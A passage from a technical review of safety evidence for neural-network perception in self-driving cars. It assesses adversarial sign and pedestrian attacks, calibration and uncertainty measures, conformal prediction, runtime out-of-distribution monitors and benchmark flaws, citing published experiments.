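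The team then redesigned the attacks for the distances that matter. Against the detector YOLOv5, average success rose from 41% to 62%, and violations at 35 mph rose from none to all ten runs. At 25 mph, the car still stopped in nine of ten runs, even after the team adjusted the attack further. The average success rate is therefore a poor guide to how an attack affects driving. A defence that lowers the rate by 20 points could prevent every violation or none, depending on the distances at which it helps.

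The zero for the original attacks is less reassuring for two other reasons. The simulator deleted detections at random in each frame, but real misses tend to cluster, and clustered misses make a tracker more likely to lose a sign. Pedestrians were also far more vulnerable than stop signs. An existing T-shirt pattern, used without redesign, led to collisions in 47% of runs across three detectors and three speeds.

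The redesigned attack works at different distances in different settings. Wu and colleagues put a patch of this type on a real stop sign and filmed it from an approaching vehicle. The patch had no effect on their undefended detector between 20 and 12 metres, but hid the sign in every frame between 8 and 4 metres.

Real cars may be harder to fool than public detectors, although *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial system on the road. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models from leading brands in the United States. They developed stickers using public detectors, put them on stop signs and speed-limit signs, and drove towards the signs at 5 mph on a rooftop car park.

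Of 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign, 28 never worked in three attempts, and two worked every time. Both successful combinations targeted stop-sign recognition in the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, against an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. With only three attempts each, however, a combination that never worked could still have a true success rate of up to 63%, at 95% confidence. The team also judged success by the dashboard's sign display, which does not show whether the car would have braked.

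Memory may be part of the explanation. Three of the cars kept a sign in memory until they had passed it, even if it had been visible for only a second and then hidden for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work throughout the approach. But memory can't explain all the results, because the car that two attacks fooled does keep stop signs in memory, and the one car without this memory resisted all six attacks. Memory also makes it easier to plant a fake sign, because the car needs to detect it only once.

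These studies measure how attacks affect vehicles, but neither compares a vehicle with and without adversarial training. The 2023 team left defences to future work, but Wu and colleagues tested their own defence in a driving simulator and report that it let the car stop safely at a sign with an adversarial patch.

### The argument for leaving attacks out

Risk assessments differ on whether developers need to address attacks at all. Willers and colleagues list defences as a mitigation for brittleness, but only if the developer first justifies a threat model. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2025) consider a sticker on a vehicle that makes a network detect an empty road. They rate the risk as high because the attack is moderately feasible and could cause a crash, and they recommend adversarial training among the treatments.

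By contrast, Schnitzer and colleagues excluded adversarial attacks for a driverless regional train, whose network marks the track in camera images. The project had judged attacks extremely unlikely in its risk analysis, and the benefit of making a model robust to them was "still questionable even among academia". Their safety case therefore requires only a written argument approved by experts in safety, AI and railways.

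The second reason is weak. The only paper cited for it, by Carlini and Wagner, dates from May 2017, a month before Mądry and colleagues published their training method. That paper cannot show that later methods fail to help, and the results for detectors show that some of them help considerably. The benefit to a whole vehicle remains in doubt.

The first reason could be enough by itself, but it rests on a judgement about one train. Pavlitska and colleagues' rating is also a judgement, and neither paper supports its view with data on how often attacks occur. The estimate for the train would be hard to apply to cars, which depend on signs that anybody can reach. The likelihood of an attack can also rise sharply once somebody publishes a pattern that works, so the argument needs a review whenever that happens. Since ISO 21448 leaves deliberate attacks to other standards, a developer can reasonably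 leave them out of this part of the safety case if a security assessment covers them.

Rarity is a stronger argument against adversarial training when combined with its cost on ordinary roads. Let $p$ be the share of stop signs that carry an attack, $g$ the reduction in misses on those signs, and $c$ the increase in misses on all the others. Let $w$ be how many times likelier a miss is to cause harm when it results from an attack. The training reduces harm if

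$$p\,w\,g>(1-p)\,c.$$

For one patch design, Wu and colleagues found that attack success fell from 72.8% to 19.0%, so $g$ is about 0.538. Recall on ordinary images fell from 51.5% to 50.3%, so $c$ is 0.012. If all misses are equally harmful, the training reduces total harm only when more than one sign in 46 carries a patch, which is implausible on any normal road. If a miss caused by an attack is 100 times as likely to cause harm, the threshold is about one sign in 4,500. However, the recall figures cover every type of object in COCO, including many small and distant ones. The loss could be much smaller for stop signs within braking distance. If it were zero, the training would reduce total harm even if only one sign were attacked.

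## Judging uncertainty estimates

Training on more varied or adversarial images makes some errors rarer, but every network still makes errors. An uncertainty estimate flags likely errors without correcting them, so that the car can slow down or rely on another sensor. Its value depends on how well it separates wrong outputs from right ones and on how the car responds.

### Uncertainty in the data and in the model

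If motion blur smears a pedestrian in a camera image, even a perfectly trained network may be unable to tell the person from a post, because the image contains too little information. This is *data uncertainty*, also called aleatoric uncertainty. *Model uncertainty*, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from gaps in training, such as a stop-sign design missing from the training images. More training images can reduce model uncertainty, but reducing data uncertainty requires a better view from another sensor or a later frame.

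A single network can estimate data uncertainty if developers train it with a suitable loss. According to Abrecht and colleagues, estimating model uncertainty requires an additional source of knowledge, such as several varied versions of the network. They also note that a neural network's uncertainty estimate is itself a prediction, so it can be wrong on unfamiliar images, just as a class label can.

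### Four ways to produce an estimate

The cheapest estimate is the confidence score that the network already outputs. A classifier computes a raw score $z_k$ for each class $k$, and the *softmax* function commonly turns these scores into confidences:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With ordinary softmax ($T=1$), raw scores of 4 for "stop sign", 1 for "speed limit" and 0 for "background" give "stop sign" a confidence of 0.94. The confidences always add up to 1, even if the object belongs to none of the listed classes. Abrecht and colleagues therefore warn against reading a confidence as the probability that a prediction is correct.

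*Temperature scaling* adjusts the temperature $T$. Developers find the value of $T$ that best fits a trained network's results on labelled images held back from training. With $T=2$, the stop sign's confidence falls to 0.74. The ranking of the classes doesn't change, so the predicted labels stay the same. The method takes almost no computing time, but it applies the same $T$ to clear and foggy images.

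*Monte Carlo dropout* makes the network's output vary. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units in the network, and developers normally disable it after training. If they leave it on, the network gives slightly different outputs $f_1,\dots,f_N$ when it processes the same image $N$ times. The mean serves as the prediction and the variance as the uncertainty:

$$\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}f_n,\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(f_n-\mu)^2$$

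A *deep ensemble* applies the same formulas to the outputs of $N$ networks, each trained separately from different random starting values. If five networks output steering angles of 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 degrees, the mean is 2 and the variance is 0.4. Angles of −6, 0, 2, 5 and 9 degrees have the same mean but a variance of 25.2, which suggests that the image is unlike those in training.

Monte Carlo dropout runs each image through one network many times, while an ensemble requires developers to train, store and run several networks. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco timed both methods on a small steering network in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024). An ensemble of five networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image and one of 50 took 17.7, while dropout with 32 passes took 13.6. Each network occupied only 4.7 megabytes, so a large object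 detector would need much more time and storage.

A method that needs more resources is not necessarily better. netidee's *Final Evaluation and Conclusion* (2025), a project report on uncertainty estimates for object detectors, compared four methods on six datasets with eight metrics. The simplest method did best.

### Calibration error

If a network is well calibrated, about 80% of its outputs with a confidence of 0.8 are right. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) measures departures from this. Evaluators sort $N$ outputs into bins $B_1,\dots,B_S$ by confidence and compare the share of right outputs in each bin, $\mathrm{acc}(B_s)$, with the average confidence, $\mathrm{conf}(B_s)$:

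$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_s)-\mathrm{conf}(B_s)\bigr|$$

Here is an invented example with 100 detections:

| Average confidence | Detections | Right | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 20 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.70 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 42 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.055 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.095. But if all 100 detections go into one bin, the average confidence is 0.765, the share of correct detections is 0.69, and the ECE is 0.075. The ECE falls because the low confidences were too low and the others too high, so the gaps partly cancel. Willers and colleagues consider this dependence on the number of bins a main drawback of the measure.

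Confidence scores with a low ECE can also be useless. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) notes that a model can achieve perfect calibration by always outputting the average rate. In the example, giving every detection a confidence of 0.69 brings the ECE to zero, but the scores then can't be used to tell which detections are wrong.

The *Brier score* penalizes this trick. It is the mean squared difference between each detection's confidence and its result, which is 1 if the detection is right and 0 if it is wrong. Assuming every detection has its bin's average confidence, the original detector scores 0.198 and the constant-confidence detector scores 0.214. Lower scores are better, so the original detector's confidences are more useful despite its worse ECE.

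### Groups and missed objects

A useful average can still hide a dangerous failure. The Lamarr Institute's *The path to secure AI* describes a pedestrian detector that finds all women and no men. If it assigns a confidence of 50% to each of 100 women and 100 men, half of its outputs are right, so the ECE is zero. But no confidence threshold can separate the correct outputs for women from the wrong ones for men.

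Real detectors have less extreme versions of this problem. *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) reports that box size biases confidence. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) measures calibration by box position and size as well as confidence. This takes a lot of data, since five bins for each of confidence, horizontal position, vertical position, width and height make $5^5=3{,}125$ cells. A safety case may not need all of these cells, but if it makes a claim about nearby pedestrians, it needs the calibration error for them.

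The Lamarr Institute's example assumes that the detector gives a confidence score even to the men it misses. An ordinary detector would output no box for them, and therefore no score. If it outputs 100 correct boxes, one around each woman, and gives each a confidence of 1, its calibration is perfect even though it misses all the men, who are half of the pedestrians.

The usual measure for detectors, *detection ECE* (D-ECE), cannot show this because it replaces accuracy with precision in the ECE formula and covers only the boxes that the detector outputs. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) argues that an evaluation limited to true and false positives ignores everything the network classified as background.

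Adding useless boxes can even improve a calibration score. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, added dummy boxes one pixel in size, with a confidence of zero. Zero is the right confidence because these boxes match no object, so the average calibration error fell although the detectors found nothing new.

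The same team then recalibrated real detectors. For a Faster R-CNN tested on 45,000 driving images, the calibration error fell from 26.5% to 9.8%. The overall detection error, which combines missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes, stayed at 73.5%. On everyday photographs, the calibration error fell from 43.3% to 17.7%, and the detection error stayed at 74.7%. Recalibration changes the confidence of existing boxes, so it cannot add a box for a missed pedestrian.

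Better detectors have the same limitation. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) calibrated Co-DETR, one of the most accurate public detectors at the time. At its chosen threshold, it found 77.3% of the objects in the COCO test images and reported no confidence for the other 22.7%. A lower threshold would recover some of these objects but also produce more false detections.

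An uncertainty score for the whole image does not need a box around the missed object. Oksuz and colleagues averaged the uncertainty of the three most confident detections in each image. In the driving tests, an image without any familiar object scored higher than an ordinary street scene about 97% of the time. But a street with three clearly visible cars would get a low score even if the detector missed a pedestrian beside them.

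### Calibration when conditions change

Ovadia and colleagues ran the best-known early comparison of how reliable uncertainty estimates remain on altered data. They applied 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths to two sets of photographs. As the distortion grew, accuracy and calibration worsened for every method. Temperature scaling worked well on unaltered images, but its calibration error rose significantly with stronger distortion.

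Ensembles performed best. The main tests used ensembles of ten networks, though five gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help under medium or strong distortion, so the ensemble's advantage was not simply due to its size. In another test, most methods still produced highly confident predictions when networks trained on handwritten digits were shown images of letters.

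*Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning with Safety-Related Metrics* (Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues, 2020) uses a measure closer to a safety decision. It examines how many errors remain among high-confidence predictions and how much performance the network loses in exchange. In the invented example, accepting only the top bin would cut the wrong detections from 31 to 8 but also discard 27 right ones. On three image-classification datasets, ensembles and a method called Learned Confidence showed the most potential to reduce the remaining errors with a moderate loss of performance.

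Researchers then tried to build calibration into the training of object detectors. *Bridging Precision and Confidence* (2023) reported that its training method, BPC, beat strong calibration baselines. Kuzucu and colleagues repeated such comparisons on COCO with one detector. Its calibration error (D-ECE) was 12.8% without calibration, 9.8% with BPC and 8.7% with the best training-based method. Isotonic regression, which needs much less computation, fits a curve that converts raw confidence into measured correctness and never slopes downwards. It reduced the error to 1.3%.

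Earlier comparisons had disadvantaged such lightweight methods by fitting them on a different collection of photographs. When Kuzucu and colleagues did the same, isotonic regression gave an error of 14.2%, worse than no calibration at all. A developer who fits confidence scores on images from one camera or city therefore needs to check them again for another.

The team also tested isotonic regression under changed conditions, using a stricter measure that compares each box's confidence with how much the box overlaps the object. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

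| Test images | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | Detection error before | Detection error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes street scenes | 20.3 | 9.0 | 57.2 | 56.8 |
| The same with synthetic fog | 18.5 | 10.0 | 69.4 | 69.5 |
| The same with mixed corruptions | 21.4 | 16.4 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| COCO photographs | 12.7 | 7.7 | 57.3 | 57.2 |
| Photographs from another collection | 16.4 | 17.2 | 72.0 | 72.0 |

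Calibration did not transfer to the other photograph collection, but it held up surprisingly well in synthetic fog. After calibration, the confidence error was only one point higher in fog than in clear images. The detection error was almost 13 points higher, however, so someone who monitored calibration alone would hardly notice that detection had got worse.

*Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) accepts that rescaling, which takes little compute, beats earlier training-based methods, but argues that training can still help where the test for a correct box is unsuitable. It studies tiny people in infrared images from drones. Shifting a 4-by-4-pixel box sideways by two pixels cuts its IoU to 0.33, while the same shift leaves a 40-by-40-pixel box at 0.90. The paper considers IoU stable for cameras on vehicles, so its argument matters less for cars.

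### Conformal prediction and its assumptions

The edges of a bounding box are continuous values, and checking their uncertainty is harder than checking a class label. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025) says that such estimates have limited use in safety-critical applications partly because they are difficult to judge. *Conformal prediction* guarantees how often a range of values contains the true value, whatever network produced the prediction.

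Suppose developers want boxes that completely cover the pedestrian at least 90% of the time. They take $n$ labelled pedestrians that played no part in training. For each one, they measure how many pixels the predicted box would have to grow on every side to cover the true box. They sort these margins and choose the one at position

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted failure rate and the brackets mean rounding up. For $n=999$ and $\alpha=0.1$, this is the 900th smallest margin. If it is 12 pixels, the software enlarges every new box by 12 pixels on each side. The enlarged box then covers a new pedestrian with a probability of at least 90%.

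This guarantee assumes that the calibration examples and the new case are *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to occur in any order. Calibration on clear images therefore gives no guarantee for images taken in fog. Video frames also violate the assumption, because a thousand frames may show only ten different pedestrians.

The guarantee is also an average over all pedestrians. If one pedestrian in ten is a child, boxes that cover 95% of adults and only 45% of children still reach 90% overall. Developers can calibrate separately for children if they have enough labelled examples. Calibration doesn't help when the detector misses a child entirely, because it only enlarges boxes the detector has already drawn.

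A related method, *conformal risk control*, can set the detector's confidence threshold so that the expected share of missed objects stays below a limit. It also requires exchangeable data, and it cannot recover an object that the detector gives no box even at the lowest threshold. A strict limit may cause many false detections.

### From an estimate to a safe response

An accurate uncertainty estimate prevents harm only if it crosses a threshold early enough and the car then responds effectively. In *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, Aravantinos and Schlicht observed that researchers often cite safety as a reason for estimating uncertainty but seldom explain the connection precisely. In *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, Weiss and Tonella (2021) studied networks with a supervisor that rejects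 uncertain predictions. Rejecting these predictions raised the accuracy of the remaining ones on four classification datasets. The tests did not involve driving, so they could not show whether a warning would come in time.

Grewal and colleagues measured the warning time in a driving simulator. A small network, trained in sunny weather, steered a car directly from camera images at 30 mph (48 km/h). The test covered 265 failures in which the car left the track. Some occurred in severe weather or darkness and others in milder rain, fog or snow. A third group occurred in sunshine, with networks that had been deliberately given defects.

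The team used uncertainty scores from normal driving to set the alarm threshold, then checked for alarms one, two and three seconds before each failure. The table averages the results over the three groups. SelfOracle raises an alarm when an image looks unfamiliar, and ThirdEye uses maps of the image regions that influence the steering.

| Method | Failures predicted 1 s ahead | 2 s ahead | 3 s ahead | Average share of alarms that were right |
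|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% | 97% | 84% | 78% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 99% | 84% | 96% |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 98% | 95% | 83% | 37% |
| SelfOracle | 94% | 79% | 64% | 60% |
| ThirdEye | 93% | 89% | 82% | 24% |

A one-second warning comes too late to stop the car, because stopping from 30 mph takes about 1.3 seconds even with braking at 10 m/s². Earlier work in the same simulator suggests that three seconds are enough to avoid a failure, so the three-second column is the most relevant. Three seconds ahead, the ensemble of five predicted every failure in severe conditions, 81% of those that the defective networks caused in sunshine, and only 70% of those in milder rain, fog or snow.

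These are strong results for a simple method, but they are probably optimistic. The team reported each method at the threshold that worked best for it, whereas a developer has to choose one in advance. The uncertainty scores also seem to come from different networks from those that drove off the track, because the team took the failures from an existing set of simulations and trained new networks to calculate the uncertainty. The system steered without detecting objects, so the experiment does not show that uncertainty can warn of a missed pedestrian.

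The simulated car also did not respond to any alarm. Grewal and colleagues left that step to future work, so their 84% is the share of failures that a car might have avoided. If braking or a handover worked in nine out of ten of those cases, the car would have avoided 76% of failures.

False alarms are harder to judge. The paper says in one place that they were counted in normal driving and in another that precision was measured in abnormal conditions. In either case, failures were far more common in the test than they would be on the road. At the ensembles' threshold, one false alarm is expected per 1,000 normal one-second periods, or 3.6 per hour. If a car would otherwise fail once every 100 hours, it would have about 360 false alarms for each failure. Braking hard at each false alarm would risk a collision from behind.

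## Judging runtime monitors

A runtime monitor can be based on an uncertainty estimate, the image itself or the activity inside the network. Many published evaluations measure how well a monitor recognises unusual images rather than how many dangerous errors it catches.

### Scores, thresholds and alarms

A monitor computes a score for each input and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. The score can be the distance between the network's internal features for the new image and those for the most similar training images. It can also measure how poorly an autoencoder, a second network, rebuilds the image after compressing it. An autoencoder learns to rebuild images like those in its training set, so a poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar image.

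Suppose three frames contain an error and get scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, while four frames without errors get 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 catches two of the errors and causes one false alarm. A threshold of 0.35 catches all three, again with one false alarm.

Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of errors caught against the share of good inputs flagged, for every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad input scores higher than a randomly chosen good one:

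$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P(s_{\text{bad}}>s_{\text{good}})$$

In the example, 10 of the 12 possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5.

The *false-positive rate at 95% detection* (FPR95) is the share of good inputs that the monitor flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the bad ones. Some papers instead set the threshold to accept 95% of the good inputs, which doesn't guarantee that the monitor catches any particular share of the bad ones.

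A monitor can have a respectable AUROC and still have a very high FPR95. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested a monitor that predicts whether a lidar detector has missed a road user in the corridor ahead of the car. On recordings of real driving, its AUROC was 0.704 and its FPR95 was 75.9%. The test set had 6,019 frames, of which 918 contained a miss. To catch 95% of those, the monitor would raise about 4,740 alarms, of which only about 870 would be correct.

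### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Both measures depend on what counts as a bad input. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, separate two definitions. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike the training data. An out-of-model-scope input is one that the network gets wrong. If $f(x)$ is the network's output and $\Omega(x)$ the correct answer, the model's scope is

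$$\mathcal{D}_f=\{x : f(x)=\Omega(x)\},$$

and a monitor should ideally reject everything outside it. The scope belongs to one particular network, so retraining changes it.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 frames, the network is wrong on 5% of the familiar frames and 30% of the unfamiliar ones.

| | Output right | Output wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar frames | 8,550 | 450 | 9,000 |
| Unfamiliar frames | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

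A perfect OOD detector, which rejects every unfamiliar frame and no others, catches 300 of the 750 errors (40%) and discards 700 correct outputs. Its alarms have an AUROC of 1 for recognising unfamiliar frames but only 0.66 for recognising errors. The share of errors it catches falls as unfamiliar frames become rarer. If they made up 1% of all frames, it would catch 30 of 525 errors (6%).

It is also hard to say when inputs become out-of-distribution (OOD). Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of small pictures in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%, with no clear step at which the pictures became OOD. By contrast, anyone with labels can check whether an output is wrong.

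OOD detection is still useful because engineers have labelled errors only for conditions they have already recorded, and because a correct output on a very strange image may be luck. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) treats OOD detection and failure prediction as complementary and assesses them together. However, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that common OOD methods mistake high uncertainty, or a large distance between features, for unfamiliarity. For example, a blurred picture of an ordinary car can produce high uncertainty without being unfamiliar. They found that larger models and more data do not remove this mismatch.

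### A perfect OOD detector put to the test

Guérin and colleagues checked how much the difference matters in practice. They tested 54 scenarios, combining three datasets of small images, two network designs and nine kinds of unfamiliar input. Three of the nine were new kinds of object, three were changes in brightness, blur or pixelation, and three were adversarial attacks.

The team knew which pictures were unfamiliar, so it could simulate a perfect OOD detector and count how many of the classifier's errors the detector caught. In the scenarios with new kinds of objects, every output on an unfamiliar picture is wrong by definition, which favours the detector. Even there, the median share of errors caught was below 93%, because the detector accepted all errors on familiar pictures. It did worse on altered and attacked pictures, where it also rejected many correct outputs.

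The team then compared six real monitors, and their ranking depended on the definition. Outside-the-Box, a monitor that rejects feature values outside the ranges seen in training, caught the largest share of errors, but the OOD evaluation did not show this advantage. A developer who chose a monitor by its OOD score could therefore pick a worse error detector.

Engineers normally fit the monitor using all the training images as examples of safe inputs, including those that the network misclassifies. In another experiment, leaving out the misclassified images slightly raised the share of errors that Outside-the-Box caught, from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in precision.

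All these results come from image classifiers, so the percentages do not apply to detectors on the road, but the logical point does, because a detector can miss an ordinary pedestrian.

### Setting a threshold without knowing the threat

Guérin and colleagues gave the monitors that needed a threshold their optimal one, but a developer has to choose it before the car meets the threat. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, studied this choice with 24 monitors and the same nine kinds of threat. For each threat, they set the threshold on four different collections of images:

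- familiar images only
- familiar images and examples of the actual threat
- familiar images and examples of the eight other threats
- all of these together

When every threshold was tested on separate images, those set with examples of the actual threat worked best. Adding examples of the other eight threats made these thresholds worse, and including the actual threat then no longer made a difference. For developers who do not know the threat, using only familiar images worked better than adding a mixture of other threats.

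The result also depended on what the threshold was supposed to maximise. The team first used the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and in 116 of 864 experiments the chosen threshold rejected every test image. If 90% of the images used for tuning are errors, rejecting everything gives an F1 score of 0.95. The team avoided this with the geometric mean

$$g=\sqrt{\text{share of errors caught}\times\text{share of correct outputs accepted}},$$

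which is zero for a monitor that rejects everything. Thresholds chosen this way also caught more errors than the common rule of accepting 95% of correct outputs.

Many papers tune a monitor on part of a test collection and evaluate it on the rest, so the tuning data already contain examples of the threat. Dang and colleagues point out that developers who had such examples would normally use them to train the network itself. A fair test of protection against unknown conditions must therefore include a condition that was not used to set the monitor's threshold.

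### Benchmarks that overlook missed objects

The standard OOD benchmark for object detectors has more basic problems. Researchers train a detector on a fixed list of classes, using either everyday photographs or driving scenes. They then run it on images that are supposed to contain none of those classes and count every box it predicts as wrong. The monitor has to distinguish these boxes from those the detector predicts in ordinary test images.

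Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) found in *FindMeIfYouCan* that many of the benchmark's "unknown" images contain known classes, such as people and dining tables. A monitor that accepts a correct box around a person therefore loses points. *SAM3-O2D2* (2026) still reports results on the benchmark and describes an "unknown" image in which a bottle, one of the known classes, is clearly visible.

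The benchmark also doesn't count missed objects. A detector trained on driving scenes output no boxes for 59% of the images in one "unknown" collection. AUROC and FPR95 use only the boxes, so the evaluation leaves out these images. A monitor gets full credit for rejecting a false detection of a car even if the detector missed a camel.

Montoya and colleagues removed the overlapping images by hand and counted how many of the labelled unknown objects the systems found. The systems found about 14% of objects that resembled a known class. When the detector was trained on driving scenes and the objects were very different from the known classes, the systems found between 3% and 9%, depending on the type of monitor. AUROC and FPR95 hardly differed between these cases.

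A monitor that scores a detector's boxes cannot detect an object that the detector has not boxed, so Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, trained the detector itself to report unusual objects as one extra class. They created the training images by using an image generator to insert such objects into street scenes. The table shows results on real images of road obstacles. VOS trains a detector to score its own boxes as familiar or unfamiliar.

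| Training | Obstacles found | Obstacles missed | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes only, every box counted | 142 | 415 | 144 |
| VOS | 16 | 541 | 17 |
| Inserted objects as an extra class | 474 | 83 | 471 |

The new method also made far more false detections, so its confidence threshold may explain part of the gain. The threshold can't explain all of the gain, because average precision, which covers all thresholds, rose from 1.4 with VOS to 47.6 with the new method. But mean average precision on known objects fell from 42.2 to 40.6. The results are evidence that better training data helps, and they suggest that some of the errors monitors are meant to catch are easier to prevent than to flag.

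Segmentation networks avoid the problem of missing boxes, because a monitor can score every pixel. However, *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) describes flaws in two leading road-obstacle benchmarks. Both count only pixels on the road, although a real car would first need another network to find the road. They also discard detected regions smaller than 50 pixels, which hides small obstacles and scattered false alarms. In one of them, evaluators use the correct labels to choose the threshold for counting whole obstacles.

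A monitor can also rank high on a benchmark and still be unusable as an alarm. On one benchmark, a method called LR had the best score for finding whole obstacles and the second-best pixel score, but its FPR95 was 100%, meaning it would have to flag the entire road to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels. LR builds on a model that only outlines objects it has been prompted to look for, which may be why some obstacles received no useful score. On the same images, another method had an FPR95 of 1.45%, and an ensemble of networks had 82%, so the good results of ensembles in the steering experiment do not carry over to finding lost cargo.

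### Monitors that predict missed objects

Developers can also train a monitor on examples of the detector's misses. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, labelled an image unsafe if a detector missed anyone in it. Their monitor, KGFP, compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose image model. It learns to place the two sets of features close together for safe images and far apart for unsafe ones.

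The table gives the percentage of people that the detector found in the images each monitor accepted. The team set every threshold to reject 5% of safe everyday photographs and left it unchanged. The first three monitors below KGFP are OOD methods.

| Monitor | Everyday photographs | Rain, snow and fog | Average of six unusual settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 66.1 | 29.1 |
| KGFP | 84.5 | 71.4 | 34.2 |
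| GRAM | 65.4 | 67.8 | 29.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 65.1 | 68.3 | 32.8 |
| ViM | 65.5 | 67.3 | 32.4 |
| DINO features only, trained on misses | 69.1 | 65.2 | 30.0 |

On everyday photographs, the OOD methods were barely better than no monitor, because most of the detector's errors there were on familiar images. KGFP reduced the share of people missed in accepted images from 35.7% to 15.5%. The comparison favours KGFP because it learned from examples of misses and the OOD methods did not. A simpler monitor that also learned from such examples and used both sets of features reduced the share to 16.3%, so most of KGFP's gain seems to come from the examples and the combined features.

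KGFP removed images in which the detector missed people, but did not help it find more of them. Zimmermann and colleagues do not report what share of all images KGFP rejected. Its recall in new visual settings averaged 34.2% in their results, although they conclude that it reaches 85% there too. On sketches, one of those settings, ViM did better than KGFP, at 34.1% against 29.5%. Training on known misses thus helped most where the new images resembled the old ones.

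Road scenes may be harder to monitor. The lidar monitor in *TRIM*, which also learned from misses, had an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.929 for KGFP on everyday photographs, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. In the same lidar test, a nearest-neighbour method scored 0.617. Using the detector's highest confidence score to predict misses was worse than guessing, at 0.436, probably because busy scenes contain both more misses and more objects that are easy to detect.

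Salvi and colleagues tested a monitor whose rules engineers can read. It learns fuzzy rules, which assign conditions to overlapping groups, and links weather, time of day, type of road and image quality to a detector's misses. Two of the ten groups were unreliable, including dark, low-contrast city streets at night, so the team excluded them from the operational design domain (ODD). The team then tested the monitor within the remaining ODD on images from BDD100K.

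The table shows the results for dangerous misses, meaning a missed car in the area directly ahead, converted to 10,000 frames.

| Monitor | Dangerous misses caught | Dangerous misses let through | Other frames rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 15 | 23 | 4,311 |
| Naive Bayes | 22 | 35 | 3,906 |
| Decision tree | 11 | 38 | 3,956 |
| Neural network | 48 | 9 | 7,686 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0 | 50 | 320 |

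In Salvi and colleagues' test, the fuzzy monitor kept the system available but caught none of the roughly 11 dangerous misses, although they conclude that it improves safety. With so few misses, the monitor's true detection rate could still be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence. The detector missed at least one object in about 41% of frames within the ODD, which weakens the team's argument that little was left to catch because the ODD already excluded unreliable conditions. The readable rules may be useful for defining an ODD, but the experiment does not support using them as an alarm.

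### SMIRK's safety cage

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* shows how a monitor can fit into a complete safety argument. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians and runs in a simulator. When radar finds an object on a collision course, the system brakes with full force if a neural network identifies the object as a pedestrian in the camera image.

The team identified two hazards: SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for something else, which the team calls ghost braking. A driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian but can do nothing about sudden full braking. The team therefore added a monitor to SMIRK, the *safety cage*, to stop it from braking for objects that do not resemble the training data.

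The safety cage is an autoencoder that rejects an image if the mean squared difference between the image and its reconstruction exceeds 0.004. The team chose this threshold so that the cage would reject about as many validation images as there were outliers in the validation set. In Dang and colleagues' terms, the threshold relies on examples of the expected threat. The monitor is switched off for objects closer than 10 metres because its results for close-up images were very unreliable.

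The tests follow from the two hazards. SMIRK must brake in 25 simulated scenarios where a pedestrian is on a collision course, and must not brake in 13 others where the object is a sphere, cube, cone or pyramid. The team repeats all 38 scenarios with small random changes. The camera network must also meet separate limits, including a miss rate of at most 7% within 50 metres.

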